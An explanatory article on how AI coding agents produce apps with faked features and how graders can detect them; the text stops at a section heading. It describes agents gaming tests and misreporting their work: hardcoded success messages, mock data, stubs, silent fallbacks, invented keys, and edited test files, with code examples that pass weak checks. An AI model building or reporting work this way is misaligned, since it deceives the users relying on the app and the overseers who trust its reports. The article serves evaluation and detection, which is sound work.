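# Faked functionality in AI-generated applications and how to grade for it

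## What faked functionality is and how generated apps are graded

Faked functionality is a feature of a program that looks the way a user expects but doesn't do what the user requested. It is a known weakness of apps built by coding agents, which are language models that write, run and edit code over many steps with tools such as a terminal and a web browser. People who cannot program now ask these agents for whole applications, using a page of plain English or a handful of screenshots, and the agent usually starts from an empty project. The owner of such an app rarely reads its code and decides whether it works by clicking around and looking at the screen. Many automated graders judge apps in much the same way.

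The agents have improved quickly by that standard. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models a set of written app specifications, and the best model's apps passed 61.8% of the tests. By 7 October 2026, the top entry on Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* leaderboard had reached 92.39%. Both figures are based on what an automated user could see in a browser.

### From a request to a score

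Suppose a small company asks an agent for a room-booking app. The request reads: "Staff should be able to book the Blue Room. Show how many slots are free today. Each booking takes one." The room has 3 free slots, so the app must show 2 after one booking.

The agent has to write a front end, a back end and a database. The front end runs in the user's browser and here consists of the form, the "Book" button and the number on the page. The back end runs on a server and handles the data, and the database stores one row per booking. When everything works, pressing "Book" sends a message to the server. The back end checks that a slot is free, writes a row to the database and replies with the new count. The front end then shows "Booking confirmed" and changes the 3 to a 2. A colleague who opens the page on another computer also sees 2. Everyone still sees 2 after a reload, a new login or a server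 restart, a property programmers call persistence.

Some systems divide the work in the same way. *FullStack-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to plan the pages and the data, a second to build the back end and a third to build the front end on top of it. *Vibe Code Bench* gives a single agent up to five hours to build each whole app. That agent works in a container, a sealed-off workspace on a computer, with a database service, a payment service in test mode and a dummy mail server. It must also supply a start-up file so that the grader can launch all parts of each app in the same way, and an app that does not start fails every test.

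After the app is launched, a grader turns it into a score. The grader can be a scripted test, a short program with fixed clicks and fixed expected results, or a browser agent, a second AI model that operates the app from instructions in plain language. Tran and colleagues chose a browser agent because scripted tests break when two apps arrange the same page differently. For each app they wrote between 6 and 23 workflows, such as "create an account, write a post, comment on it, sign out", with about ten small steps in each. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed, and the app's score is the share of workflows that pass. Vals AI puts the cost of grading at 10 to 20 dollars per app.

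A third kind of grader, the model judge, assesses an app without operating it. In *UI2App*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a language model read each app's source code and look at pictures of its pages. On a subset of 45 app designs, the model and people who had used the running apps agreed on whether a feature worked in 81.8% of the cases that both considered applicable. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) used a combined approach in which one model planned a list of clicks, a script carried them out in a real browser, and another model scored the recording together with the code.

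### A check that a printed message can pass

Scripted tests and browser agents both perform what testers call end-to-end checks: they use the running app as a user would. A short one for the booking app, written for the browser-automation tool Playwright, could look like this:

```js
test("a user can book the Blue Room", async ({ page }) => {
  await page.goto("/rooms/blue");
  await page.getByLabel("Name").fill("Ada");
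  await page.getByRole("button", { name: "Book" }).click();
  await expect(page.getByText("Booking confirmed")).toBeVisible();
});
```

The script opens the page, types a name, presses the button and waits for two words to appear. The following page passes:

```html
<p>3 slots free</p>
<form onsubmit="event.preventDefault();
    document.getElementById('msg').textContent = 'Booking confirmed'">
  <label>Name <input></label>
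  <button>Book</button>
</form>
<p id="msg"></p>
```

This page has no server or database behind it. The form's code stops the browser from sending anything and prints the message, whatever the user has typed. The page still shows 3 free slots for the Blue Room, however many people submit the form.

The example fakes functionality in two common ways. "Booking confirmed" is a hardcoded response, a fixed answer written into the code where the program should have computed one. The 3 is mock data, an invented value used where the app should read real records. An agent could also write a stub, a function that other code can call but that does little or no work, such as a `saveBooking` function that only returns "ok".

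Lu and colleagues describe a generated website that showed a success notice when a visitor submitted a form, without processing or storing anything. When they compared several agent systems, they explicitly told each one to build a back end, but many still often used mock data instead.

The script would catch the page above if one more line required it to show "2 slots free" after the click. That line would not catch a page that subtracts one from a number in the browser and loses the change on reload. A fake can also pass because of how the grader adds up its results. Under a 90% rule, a ten-step workflow can pass with one failure, so a fake earns full credit for that workflow if the only step it fails is the one that reads the number of free slots. Tran and colleagues allow this margin so that minor errors do not fail a working app, which is reasonable, but the rule gives decisive and trivial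 steps the same weight.

An app can also look right without working. In one comparison by Chen and colleagues, two models built a shop from the same screenshots, and a tester pressed "Add to Cart" twice and then opened the cart. The cart in Claude Sonnet 4.6's shop kept count. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's shop matched the screenshots more closely, but its cart did not register the purchases. Chen and colleagues call such an app a "behaviorally inert façade". It is easier to catch than the booking page because the first click exposes it, while the booking page responds to a click with the message the user hoped to see.

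### Fakes, bugs, unfinished work and prototypes

A feature counts as faked when the requested behaviour is missing but the app or the agent presents it as there. These two tests distinguish a fake in the booking app from three things that can look the same on screen.

| Case | What the "Book" button does | Requested behaviour absent? | Presented as there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | Prints "Booking confirmed" and saves nothing | Yes | Yes |
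| Ordinary bug | Saves the booking under the wrong date, so the count stays at 3 | No: the code attempts it and gets it wrong | Yes |
| Unfinished, and reported so | Nothing; the agent's closing message states that bookings do not work yet | Yes | No |
| Agreed prototype | Prints "Booking confirmed" in a mock-up that the user ordered | No: the user did not ask for saving | Only as a mock-up |

Fakes are hardest to distinguish from bugs, since both can put a false message on the screen. "Absent" has to mean that nothing in the app carries out the behaviour or tries to. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026), an experience report on AI-assisted software development, describes four features that passed the full set of tests and a quick automated browser run, yet failed in use. One was meant to generate text with a language model but silently produced nothing, because a length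 limit cut off the model's reply. The tests could not detect this because they used a stand-in for the model. A user who saw an empty result on a normal-looking page might think the feature was faked, but the code did call a real model, and the fault was in a setting.

Some cases are hard to classify as either a bug or faked functionality. For example, a "Book" button might try to save the booking, hit a database error, discard the error and display "Booking confirmed" anyway. A grader could label the failed save a bug and the false confirmation a fake, but the app fails the booking check under either label.

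Unfinished work differs from a fake only in what the user learns about it. A greyed-out button marked "not available yet" misleads nobody, but a source code comment that reads "to do: connect the database" is not enough disclosure, because the person who asked for the app in plain English will probably never see it. The agent can tell that person about the gap in its closing message, but this doesn't help staff who later open the page and read that their room is booked, so the second test covers the app as well as the agent. A reported gap still loses the points for the missing feature, but the owner knows what remains to be built.

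Agents can make such reports when given a way to. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave agents programming problems with defective tests and, in some runs, a tool for reporting the defect. When agents filed a report, they did not also cheat on the tests in 98.7% of cases. The problems were short puzzles, so this figure does not carry over directly to whole apps.

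When users ask for a prototype, they are asking for invented data. Lovable, which sells an app-building agent, recommends in its documentation that beginners start with mock data and connect a database once they like the layout. Replit, which offers a similar product, contrasts a design mock-up, which is "Visual only (no saving)" and shows what a login looks like, with a built app, which stores real data and has a working login. Researchers also ask for such apps. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a collection of practice environments for AI agents that operate computers, contains copies of well-known web apps with the login removed, artificial data, and stubs in place of functions such as payment processing. Its documentation lists these changes.

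An agreed prototype and a fake can therefore have identical code. If the Lovable user next writes "now save the bookings properly", and the agent says it has done so but leaves the mock data in place, the prototype becomes a fake even though its code has not changed. A grader needs the user's request, including any later messages that changed it, to tell the two apart.

### Specification gaming, reinforcement learning and the question of intent

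The booking page that only prints a message is a case of specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the measure of a task without achieving its purpose. The company wanted to stop two people from booking a room for the same slot, but the test checked only that the words "Booking confirmed" appeared. The Qwen Team describe every test, scoring guide and model judge as a proxy for human intent. They call a wrong solution that passes a false positive, and they treat reward hacking as a special case of this error. Held-out tests are a partial remedy because the agent never sees them while it works, so it cannot write its code to fit them. But a held-out test that looks only for "Booking confirmed" would also pass the fake page.

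In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For coding tasks, the reward often depends only on whether the tests passed. Suppose the grader is the short script above, and one attempt produces the real booking app while another produces the page with the printed message. Both earn the same reward, so training reinforces both. In the Qwen Team's analysis, false positives during training strengthen incorrect behaviour in this way. A weak check that would only mis-score one app in an evaluation can therefore affect the apps a model builds later if it is used in training.

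Words like "faked" and "gaming" suggest that the agent meant to deceive, and it is disputed whether a language model can intend anything. Graders don't have to settle that question, because they can apply both tests in the definition by checking what the app does and what claims appear in the app and the agent's messages. Gomez also defined reward hacking by observable behaviour in her experiment, and she fixed the definition before analysing the results. A run counted as reward hacking if the agent wrote in a canned answer or altered the test files, whatever its reasons. Altering the test files counted even when the submitted solution later proved correct.

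Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also don't consider motive in *TestJack*, a system that re-examines code that has already passed a benchmark's tests. The system rejects a submission when it can produce a new test that meets three conditions: the test checks something the request requires, a known correct solution passes it, and the submission fails it. Anyone can rerun the test and see the failure. For the booking app, the test would be "read 3, book, read 2". The second condition is harder to meet for generated apps, which seldom come with a correct version to compare against. Vals AI instead has software engineers verify three times that each test passes when the feature works and fails when it is broken or missing.

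Yao and colleagues used this method to reject 1,545 (about 34%) of 4,487 submissions that five coding benchmarks had counted as successes. The rejections include both overlooked requirements and tricks that look deliberate, so the figure measures how much fixed tests let through and is not a rate of faking. Their system also sets aside cases where the request was too vague to blame the submission. If the company had never written that each booking takes one slot, a grader would have to decide whether any reasonable reader would have understood that anyway, which in this case they would.

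The app fails whatever the agent's motive, because the Blue Room still shows 3 free slots, but motive matters for other decisions. The Qwen Team distinguish an agent that passes because the tests checked too little from one that searched for a shortcut, such as a copy of the official solution online. They read the record of the agent's commands to find out which happened. A developer needs to know this when deciding whether to repair the tests or retrain the model, and a customer needs to know it when deciding whether to trust the agent's next closing message.

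## The forms a faked feature takes and the tests each one passes

A coding agent can leave out any step of a booking, from the button's code to the database row or the email an outside company sends, and still put "Booking confirmed" on the screen. The nine forms below are ordered by where the missing step is, starting at the button and ending with outside companies. The step's position matters to a grader because a check exposes a fake only if its result depends on the missing step.

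The code examples include only what is relevant to the fake. They use React, a common library for building front ends, and Express, a common one for back ends. An assertion is a line in a test that checks whether something is true, such as "these words are visible".

### 1. A control with no event handler

```jsx
<button className="primary">Book</button>
```

One form is a button with no event handler, the function that runs when a user clicks, types or drags. The style sheet can still change the button's colour under the mouse, but a click has no effect. `expect(button).toBeEnabled()` passes, and so does a comparison of the page with a reference screenshot. A test step that only clicks the button also passes, because Playwright reports an error only when it cannot perform the click.

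Chen and colleagues describe a browser synthesizer that six models had to rebuild from screenshots. Four drew convincing note pads that produced no sound. In Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's code, each pad was a styled button without a handler. Only Kimi K2.5 wrote code to generate a tone, and the sixth model's app did not build. In another task, GPT-5.4 drew a text editor with a full formatting toolbar, but users could not type in the pane below it. Replit calls these "Potemkin interfaces".

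The models in that experiment were given only pictures, with no written request for sound, so the silent pads are partly a failure to infer what the user wanted. The booking app's failure can't be explained this way, because the request explicitly included booking.

### 2. A success message with no request sent

```jsx
async function book() {
  setStatus("Saving...");
  await new Promise(done => setTimeout(done, 800));
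  setStatus("Booking confirmed");
}
```

The user clicks, sees "Saving..." for most of a second and then sees "Booking confirmed". The pause imitates the time a server would need, but nothing leaves the browser. A test that checks for "Booking confirmed" passes, and so does a more careful test that first checks for "Saving...".

Fakes of this kind can include real input checks. If the page also rejects an empty name, a test that leaves the name blank and looks for an error message will pass. The booking form then passes two tests, one for accepting good input and one for rejecting bad input, even though it cannot book anything.

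### 3. A list or dashboard drawn from mock data

```jsx
const bookings = [
  { time: "09:00", name: "Priya Shah" },
  { time: "11:00", name: "Tom Becker" },
  { time: "14:00", name: "Lena Ortiz" },
];

return <Table rows={bookings} />;
```

In this form, the application shows the user invented data. The office manager opens "Today's bookings" and finds three names that nobody entered. Searching and sorting work, because the code for them is real and operates on the invented rows. A test asserting that the table has four rows (three bookings and a header) passes.

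The list also passes a persistence test that only compares the page before and after a reload, because its rows are part of the program and come back identical every time. A visitor who doesn't know what the list should contain has no reason to doubt it.

Mock data can also replace a feature that used to work. In *Stop using mock data!*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes building an app with AI Studio, Google's app-building tool, to list the domains on the user's servers. The app got its data from a working web service the user had written. As the user added functions one at a time, the tool repeatedly broke an existing one, sometimes by replacing its data with invented data. The user could recognise the wrong entries because the servers were their own. This is a single complaint, but it illustrates why a feature that has passed a test needs to be tested again after each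 edit to the app.

### 4. State held only in the page's memory

```jsx
const [free, setFree] = useState(3);

return <>
  <p>{free} slots free</p>
  <button onClick={() => setFree(free - 1)}>Book</button>
</>;
```

State is what an app has to remember between clicks. React's `useState` keeps it in the memory of the open page. If an app stores its count of free slots only there, taking a slot lowers the count from 3 to 2, and a test passes if it only checks that "2 slots free" is visible after the click. But reloading the page resets the count to 3, and a colleague on another computer sees 3 the whole time.

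Whether the value is kept when the user moves to another page of the app depends on where in memory it is stored. Chen and colleagues distinguish state that belongs to one component (whether a menu is open), state that several components share (a filter and the list it filters), and state that must last across pages (a shopping cart). Many React apps change pages without a full reload, so a store at the top level of the app keeps its contents.

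Two testers could write the same check and get opposite results, depending on how their scripts reach the "My bookings" page. A script that books a slot and then clicks the link to that page finds the booking, but one that opens the page's address directly with `page.goto` reloads the app and finds nothing.

A memory-only feature can also work in one part of the interface but not another. In a shop that GPT-5.4 built for Chen and colleagues, "Add to Cart" raised the number on the cart icon to 1, but the cart page still showed "Your shopping cart is empty" because it never read the list that the button had changed. A test that checked only the icon would have passed.

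### 5. State held only in the browser's local storage

```js
const bookings = JSON.parse(localStorage.getItem("bookings") || "[]");

function book(name, slot) {
  bookings.push({ name, slot });
  localStorage.setItem("bookings", JSON.stringify(bookings));
}
```

Local storage is where the browser keeps data for each website on the user's device. A booking saved there survives a reload and a restart of the computer. It also survives a new login if the user logs in with the same browser and the app doesn't clear the data. Restarting the server doesn't affect the booking, because the server never had it. So the test "book, reload, expect 2 slots free" passes, and the other usual tests of persistence also pass if they are run in a single browser.

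If the app stores a booking only in the user's browser, a colleague on another computer still sees 3 free slots, and both can book the same one. Playwright gives each test a fresh browser profile by default, but a reload within one test keeps the profile and its stored data. A grader has to open a second profile to see that the booking doesn't reach other users.

In Chen and colleagues' to-do task, models given the same screenshots implemented the app's functions differently. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Qwen3.5 displayed a task list from fixed mock data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote working functions to add and change tasks but kept the changes only in memory. Kimi K2.5 copied every change to local storage. Chen and colleagues tested Kimi's version by placing three tasks in local storage and reloading the page, which then showed three tasks, one of them completed. Local storage is a good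 solution for a personal to-do list, and becomes a fake only when the request calls for more, as the booking app's does.

### 6. A server endpoint that returns a hardcoded response

```js
app.post("/api/bookings", (req, res) => {
  res.status(201).json({ ok: true, slotsLeft: 2 });
});
```

An endpoint is a server address to which the page sends requests. When the endpoint is faked, the front end may still be entirely genuine. It collects the name, sends it, waits for the reply and displays it. The user sees "Booking confirmed" and "2 slots free". A grader who watches the network traffic sees the request and a reply with status 201, the standard code for "created". Assertions on the status, the reply's format and the number 2 all pass, but the server has ignored the name and stored nothing.

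A second booking exposes the fake, because the reply is 2 again. A reload usually exposes it too, since the page fetches the number of free slots from the server and gets the original 3. A reload can therefore catch this fake on the server but miss the local-storage fake in the browser. Fewer kinds of check can detect a fake further from the interface, but it isn't always harder to expose.

Lu and colleagues built their own benchmark, FullStack-Bench, partly because earlier ones such as WebGen-Bench focus on front-end interactions and do not properly verify the server and database.

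A number in the reply is worth checking when it equals the number in a test. Yao and colleagues treat exact expected outputs and test-specific names in the code as possible signs of hardcoding, but warn that common constants such as 0 usually mean nothing. A 2 on its own proves little, but it is stronger evidence of hardcoding if the function containing it never reads the database.

A partly real server can be more convincing than a fixed reply. In *My Coding Agent Lied to Me (And I Have the Screenshots)*, Sadogursky (2026) describes asking Claude Code for an assistant that answers questions about the Delta and United loyalty programmes. The agent wrote the programmes' rules into the source code from what the model had learned in training. Some of those rules were years out of date, so the finished app confidently gave old information. A test that checks for a relevant answer about Delta's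 Platinum status would pass such an app, and only someone who knew the current rules would fail it. Sadogursky worked for Tessl and used its product to build a second, better version, so his comparison of the two versions deserves some caution, but his description of the hardcoded rules doesn't depend on that comparison.

### 7. A stub behind a complete-looking interface

```js
async function isSlotFree(room, slot) {
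  return true;
}

app.post("/api/bookings", async (req, res) => {
  const { room, slot, name } = req.body;
  if (!(await isSlotFree(room, slot)))
    return res.status(409).json({ error: "Slot already taken" });
  await db.insert("bookings", { room, slot, name });
  res.status(201).json({ slotsLeft: await countFree(room) });
});
```

The only fake part here is the availability check, `isSlotFree`, which always returns "yes". The server receives the booking, writes a row and counts the free slots from the database. The app therefore passes a test that checks whether the count drops from 3 to 2 after a booking and stays at 2 after a reload. A colleague on another computer also sees 2, and a grader who opens the database finds the row. The code contains an error message for a slot that someone else has taken, but the app never shows it, so two people can book the Blue Room for 9:00 and both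 receive a confirmation.

Yao and colleagues describe a related pattern, "stub-with-tested-veneer", in which the few functions that the tests call are real, while other requested functions are missing or do nothing. They rate it as a severe fault. An agent can produce this pattern without seeing the tests, because it is easy to guess that a tester will try a successful booking first. Testers are less likely to check whether the application refuses a double booking, cancels a booking, or exports last month's records.

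In an example Anthropic published in March 2026, an engineer there had a group of Claude agents build a browser-based music studio, with one agent planning, another building and a third reviewing. In its first round of feedback, the reviewing agent praised the design but listed core features that were "display-only". Users could not drag a clip along the timeline, for example. In the second round, it reported that the record button switched on and off without capturing anything from the microphone. A test that clicked the button and checked that it switched on would have passed.

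One dead feature in that post was an ordinary bug rather than a stub. In an earlier game-making app, characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the keyboard, because the connection between the character definitions and the game engine was broken.

### 8. A silent fallback to sample data

Suppose the company already keeps its meetings in an online calendar and asks the agent to read the free slots from there.

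```js
async function getFreeSlots(room) {
  try {
    const res = await fetch(`${CALENDAR_URL}/rooms/${room}/free`, {
      headers: { Authorization: `Bearer ${process.env.CALENDAR_TOKEN}` },
    });
    if (!res.ok) throw new Error("Calendar unavailable");
    return await res.json();
  } catch {
    return ["09:00", "11:00", "14:00"];
  }
}
```

The part after `try` fetches the free slots from the calendar. If anything goes wrong, the part after `catch` runs instead and returns three invented times. This second path is called a fallback.

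An app that offers free slots from its owner's calendar can work at the demonstration and show fake slots later. At the demonstration, the owner enters a meeting at 11:00, sees that slot disappear from the app and correctly concludes that the two systems are connected. Three weeks later the access token expires, and the app starts offering 9:00, 11:00 and 14:00 every day, whatever the calendar contains. A test for at least one free slot on the page passes both before and after the token expires.

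A broken connection normally produces an error message or an empty list, but the fallback shows believable data instead. The successful demonstration didn't reveal this because the `catch` path did not run that day. When it does run, nobody will notice unless a tester has deliberately cut the connection or a user happens to know that the Blue Room is busy at 11:00.

The expired token is an ordinary fault, but the invented list the app then shows as the calendar's contents is a fake.

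Several developers have described this pattern from their own work. Goedecke, in *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, reports it in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. He asked Codex to group a wiki's pages by topic, a job for the Louvain method, an established clustering algorithm. He writes that agents given such a task usually add a simpler fallback, such as grouping pages alphabetically, and a careless developer cannot tell which method produced the result. He has also seen apps return a hardcoded response when a call to a language model fails, and agents fill part of a data set with placeholders. He finds this most damaging in prototypes, because developers trying out an idea seldom read the code line by line and may judge the fallback instead of the idea.

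Tests can miss the switch too. The development blog timetobuildbob describes a tool that should have asked a language model to propose features for a new product. The access key never reached the running program, so the tool silently used generic templates. For a habit tracker, it proposed functions to create, read, update and delete an "item" instead of features like streaks and reminders. The tests passed because they replaced the function that calls the model with a stand-in, which skipped the step that looked for the key.

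Some faked features never work, even on the first day. AI Paper Delta's *After months with Claude Code, the biggest time sink isn't bugs* summarises a developer's account of an app whose login to an outside service had failed from the start. The code caught the error and returned sample data, and nobody noticed for three days. AI Productivity's *The Claude Code Problem No One Warns You About* appears to retell the same story, so the two should count as one second-hand account.

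Complaints from a few developers can't establish how common this is, but the makers of the agents know about it. The starting prompt recommended in OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.3-Codex forbids "success-shaped fallbacks" and requires the agent to let errors show.

An ordinary bug can fail just as silently. *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an app that should have changed its display when a concert began. One fix made the database return times as text, and a later change made the program expect them in another format. The program kept running, found no shows and did nothing for two days. From the outside this looks like form 8, but the app displayed no invented data, and the code was meant to do what its developer had asked for.

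### 9. An invented key or an imitation of an outside service

Some features depend on another company. If the booking app has to take a deposit and email a receipt, it needs accounts with a payment service and a mail service, and each account comes with a secret key that identifies the customer. An agent working alone usually has neither key. It can stop and ask, or it can write something like this:

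```js
const mail = new MailService(process.env.MAIL_KEY || "key-123456");

async function chargeDeposit(card, amount) {
  await new Promise(done => setTimeout(done, 1200));
  return { status: "succeeded", id: "pay_" + Date.now() };
}
```

The first line uses a made-up key if it finds no real one, and the mail company will reject every message sent with that key. The function below it waits a little over a second and returns a payment number based on the current time, without contacting a payment company. The user sees "Deposit paid, reference pay_1791374400000" and waits for a receipt.

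This form can pass checks that go well beyond what's on the screen. The reference number has the right format and differs from one payment to the next. If the server stores the result, the database has a row marked "paid" that survives a restart and looks the same to every user. The fake shows up outside the app, where the payment company has no record of the payment and the customer gets no receipt by email.

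DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, documented failures of this kind while building more than 15 apps with five coding tools, including Cursor, Replit and Claude. It sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns, one of which is failing to integrate outside services. Agents sometimes wrote code that appeared to change something on the screen rather than code that worked, and they invented keys or other settings instead of asking the user for real ones.

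DAPLab's example is a journal app with a button labelled "Generate AI Summary". The agent had used a placeholder key, so the call to the language model failed. The app then showed the same text, beginning "Today was a good day…", whatever the journal entry said. This combines two forms of faking, an invented key that makes the call fail and a fallback that hides the failure. A test that checks only whether a summary appears after the click would pass, and the text would look right to a user whose day had been good.

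In another version of the journal app, the agent's code caught a server error and logged it only to the browser's developer console, while the page stayed on "Generating…". This is bad error handling, but the user gets no summary and will soon suspect that something is broken. Sadogursky's airline app did slightly better when its key was missing, since it displayed an error, though a useless one ("Please try again"). Neither app presented an invented result as real in these cases.

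DAPLab's account is good evidence that these failures occur in tools people use. It can't be used to estimate how often current agents fail, because it doesn't give the number of failures for each pattern and its tests date from November 2025, when the Claude and Cline set-ups ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Deciding doubtful cases from the request

Several of the snippets above would be correct in a different app. Local storage is a sensible choice for a notes app that one person uses on one device, because it needs no account or server and keeps the notes private. TodoMVC is a to-do app that programmers build in many web frameworks to compare them. Its specification, which one of those frameworks, Seed, reproduces in its tutorial, tells developers to save the tasks in local storage. Vue.js' *TodoMVC Example* saves them there and describes itself as fully compliant. A grader that failed every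 app without a database would reject that example.

To decide such cases, the grader works out from the request who must see the effect of an action, on which devices and for how long, and whether anything has to happen outside the app. The grader then checks whether the code meets these requirements. If it falls short, the feature is fake unless the user agreed to the shortfall or the app discloses it where someone would rely on the feature.

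| Request | How far the effect must reach | Sufficient | Not sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A notes app for my phone" | The same browser, after a restart | Local storage | Page memory |
| "Notes on my phone and my laptop" | Two devices | A server with a database | Local storage |
| "Staff should be able to book the Blue Room" | Every colleague's browser | A server with a database | Local storage |
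| "Show me what a bookings dashboard could look like" | The screen only | Sample rows with a label | Sample rows that pass for real ones |
| "Email each guest a receipt" | The guest's inbox | A working mail service | A message that reads "Receipt sent" |

Words such as "staff", "share", "sync", "email" and "pay" imply that the effect must reach beyond one browser, while "my" often implies that it can stay there. Even when local storage is the right choice, the app has to do what it claims. Vue.js warns that its embedded example cannot save anything if the browser blocks third-party data. An app that showed "Saved" in that situation would be faking the save.

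Sample rows are fine when a label makes clear what they are. The label should sit next to the data and disappear when real data arrive. A line of small print in Sadogursky's airline app read "Information may not reflect the most current program terms." That is too weak, because a traveller would take it for routine legal caution and not suspect that the rules came from a language model's old training data. AI Paper Delta's example of a banner, "Showing cached data from 2 hours ago", is better because it gives users what they need to decide whether to trust the page. In the booking app, the label "Sample bookings: calendar not connected" would make the silent fallback acceptable.

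Disclosure can cover a whole product. *SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that monitor websites, includes ten imitations of popular web apps. The apps have real servers and databases, but their data are synthetic, and the paper calls them a "convincing facade" that nobody should mistake for a production system. Disclosure also covers the practice apps in *CUA-Gym*, although their payment stubs match form 9 almost exactly.

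Payment services offer a middle option, a test mode in which the app contacts the real company but no money moves. An agent that connects the booking app to a test mode and tells the owner to replace the test key before launch has done honest work. The snippet that invents a payment number fakes the feature, although both apps show the same receipt and neither has collected a deposit.

Some requests leave open where the data should be stored. "Make me an expense tracker" could reasonably mean a private list on one laptop or an account the user can open on any device. An agent that picks local storage and mentions the choice in its closing message should pass. A grader who wants the expenses to appear on a second device has to include that in the request.

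## How often faked features have been found

No reliable figure exists for how often coding agents fake features. The closest studies count interactions that don't work, deviations from a specification, or mocks in test files. These counts mix fakes with ordinary bugs and missing features, and the studies rarely record what users learned about the problem.

The results also vary widely with the set-up. When six models rebuilt apps from screenshots alone, the best earned just over a third of the points for working interactions. Three coding tools worked instead from detailed written specifications, and none of the 45 apps in the main comparison lost its data after a restart.

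### Apps built from screenshots alone

Chen and colleagues captured 600 screenshots of 95 web apps from open-source projects. They gave six models 3 to 14 screenshots of one app at a time and asked for a working copy. They told the models to "implement the interactions implied by the screenshots" but didn't list any.

Each model planned a list of files and then wrote them all. If the app failed to build or its home page stayed blank, the model received the error messages and had up to three rounds to repair it. It never clicked through the finished app, as a coding agent would, so it had no chance to find dead buttons.

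The benchmark has three measures. Executability is whether the app builds and shows a home page with meaningful content. Visual fidelity, scored from 0 to 100, measures how closely the text blocks on each page match the original in size, wording, position and colour. A program calculates this score without an AI judge. The interaction score, also from 0 to 100, covers what the app does.

For the interaction score, two experts first listed what each set of screenshots implied. They chose from seven kinds of interaction: switching something on or off, expanding a menu, searching or sorting a list, editing data, checking a form, showing a notification, and keeping state across pages. Each kind on the list gets a weight that follows the three levels of state described earlier: 1 for one component, 2 for several components and 3 for state that lasts across pages. The score for one app is then:

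$$Q=\frac{\sum_i y_i \cdot \min(w_i^{\text{gen}},\, w_i^{\text{ref}}) \cdot r_i}{\sum_i w_i^{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $w^{\text{ref}}$ is the weight the screenshots call for and $w^{\text{gen}}$ is the weight of what the model built. The variable $y$ is 1 if the app contains that kind of interaction and 0 if it doesn't, and $r$ is 1 if the interaction works, 0.5 if it partly works and 0 if it fails. Only the smaller weight counts, so a model loses points for building less than the screenshots call for but gains none for building more.

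Suppose the screenshots of the booking app imply three interactions, and a model builds them as follows:

| Interaction | Weight called for | Weight built | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch between day and week view | 1 | 1 | Works (1) | 1 |
| Filter the list of rooms | 2 | 2 | Works (1) | 2 |
| Keep a booking visible on every page | 3 | 2 | Partly works (0.5) | 1 |

The new booking appears on the page where the user made it but not on "My bookings", so the last row earns 1 point out of 3. The app scores 4 out of 6, or 0.67. A copy in which only the day and week switch works scores 1 out of 6, or 0.17. A model's overall score is the average over all apps, multiplied by 100, and an app that never runs counts as 0. A model that produced these two apps and a third that failed to build would score about 28.

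The actual results were:

| Model | Apps that ran after repairs | Visual fidelity | Interaction score | Interaction score, running apps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 71.3 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 55.5 | 19.7 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 82.1% | 58.5 | 15.3 | 18.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 97.9% | 73.2 | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.2% | 58.8 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.6% | 33.2 | 4.6 | 8.7 |

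Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview produced the most visually accurate copies but came fourth on interaction. A grader that only compared screenshots would have ranked it first. The last column excludes apps that never ran, since a page that fails to load can't be mistaken for a working one. Excluding them raises some scores, but build failures don't explain most of the missing behaviour.

The models did worst on keeping state from one page to the next, which 57 of the apps required. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 15.8 on this part, and the other five models scored at most 3.5. A shopping cart can meet this standard even if it is held only in the page's memory.

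These scores come from GPT-6 Luna, the model judge described earlier, which agreed with human testers on about four outcomes in five. Most of its errors cancelled out in the averages, so it ranked the six models in the same order as the testers did, and its scores differed from theirs by 1.57 points on average. The largest difference was 3.78 points, in Kimi K2.5's favour. A judge like this is good enough to compare models over many apps, but too unreliable to decide whether a particular button works.

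Chance also affects the scores. When each model built 45 of the apps three times, Gemini's interaction score ranged from 6.1 to 12.9, while Claude's stayed between 36.5 and 37.3.

### Dead features in individual apps

A few of the apps received a closer inspection. For four features, the six models' versions divide like this:

| Feature | Worked | Partly worked | Looked right but did nothing | App did not build |
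|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music pads play a note | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Quiz checks the answer and awards points | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| To-do app imports a file dropped onto it | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| To-do app keeps changed tasks after a reload | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Only Claude Sonnet 4.6's quiz compared the chosen answer with the correct one and added the points. Kimi K2.5's "Check" button moved the user on without marking anything, and in the other four versions the button had no event handler. The last row covers the to-do app described earlier. Only Kimi's version kept its data after a reload. Claude's version, which stored data only in memory, counts as partly working.

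In 14 of these 24 cases, a feature looked right but did nothing. Chen and colleagues picked these apps to illustrate differences between models, so this share can't be used as a rate of faking. The scores for the 95 apps better show how often interactions were missing, though they don't distinguish a fake from a failed attempt.

Calling these features fakes is also questionable. As with the silent music pads, the models had to guess the required behaviour, and some may have treated the task as copying a picture. There was also no test they could pass by cheating, so an inert page here isn't proof of specification gaming. Clicking a dead "Check" button does nothing, so the user sees no sign of success either.

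The study shows that models can produce convincing interfaces with very little functionality behind them, even without an incentive to deceive a grader. It provides much less evidence about faked server features, because the models worked in a fixed front-end project and most of the interactions needed only the browser.

### Apps built from a written specification

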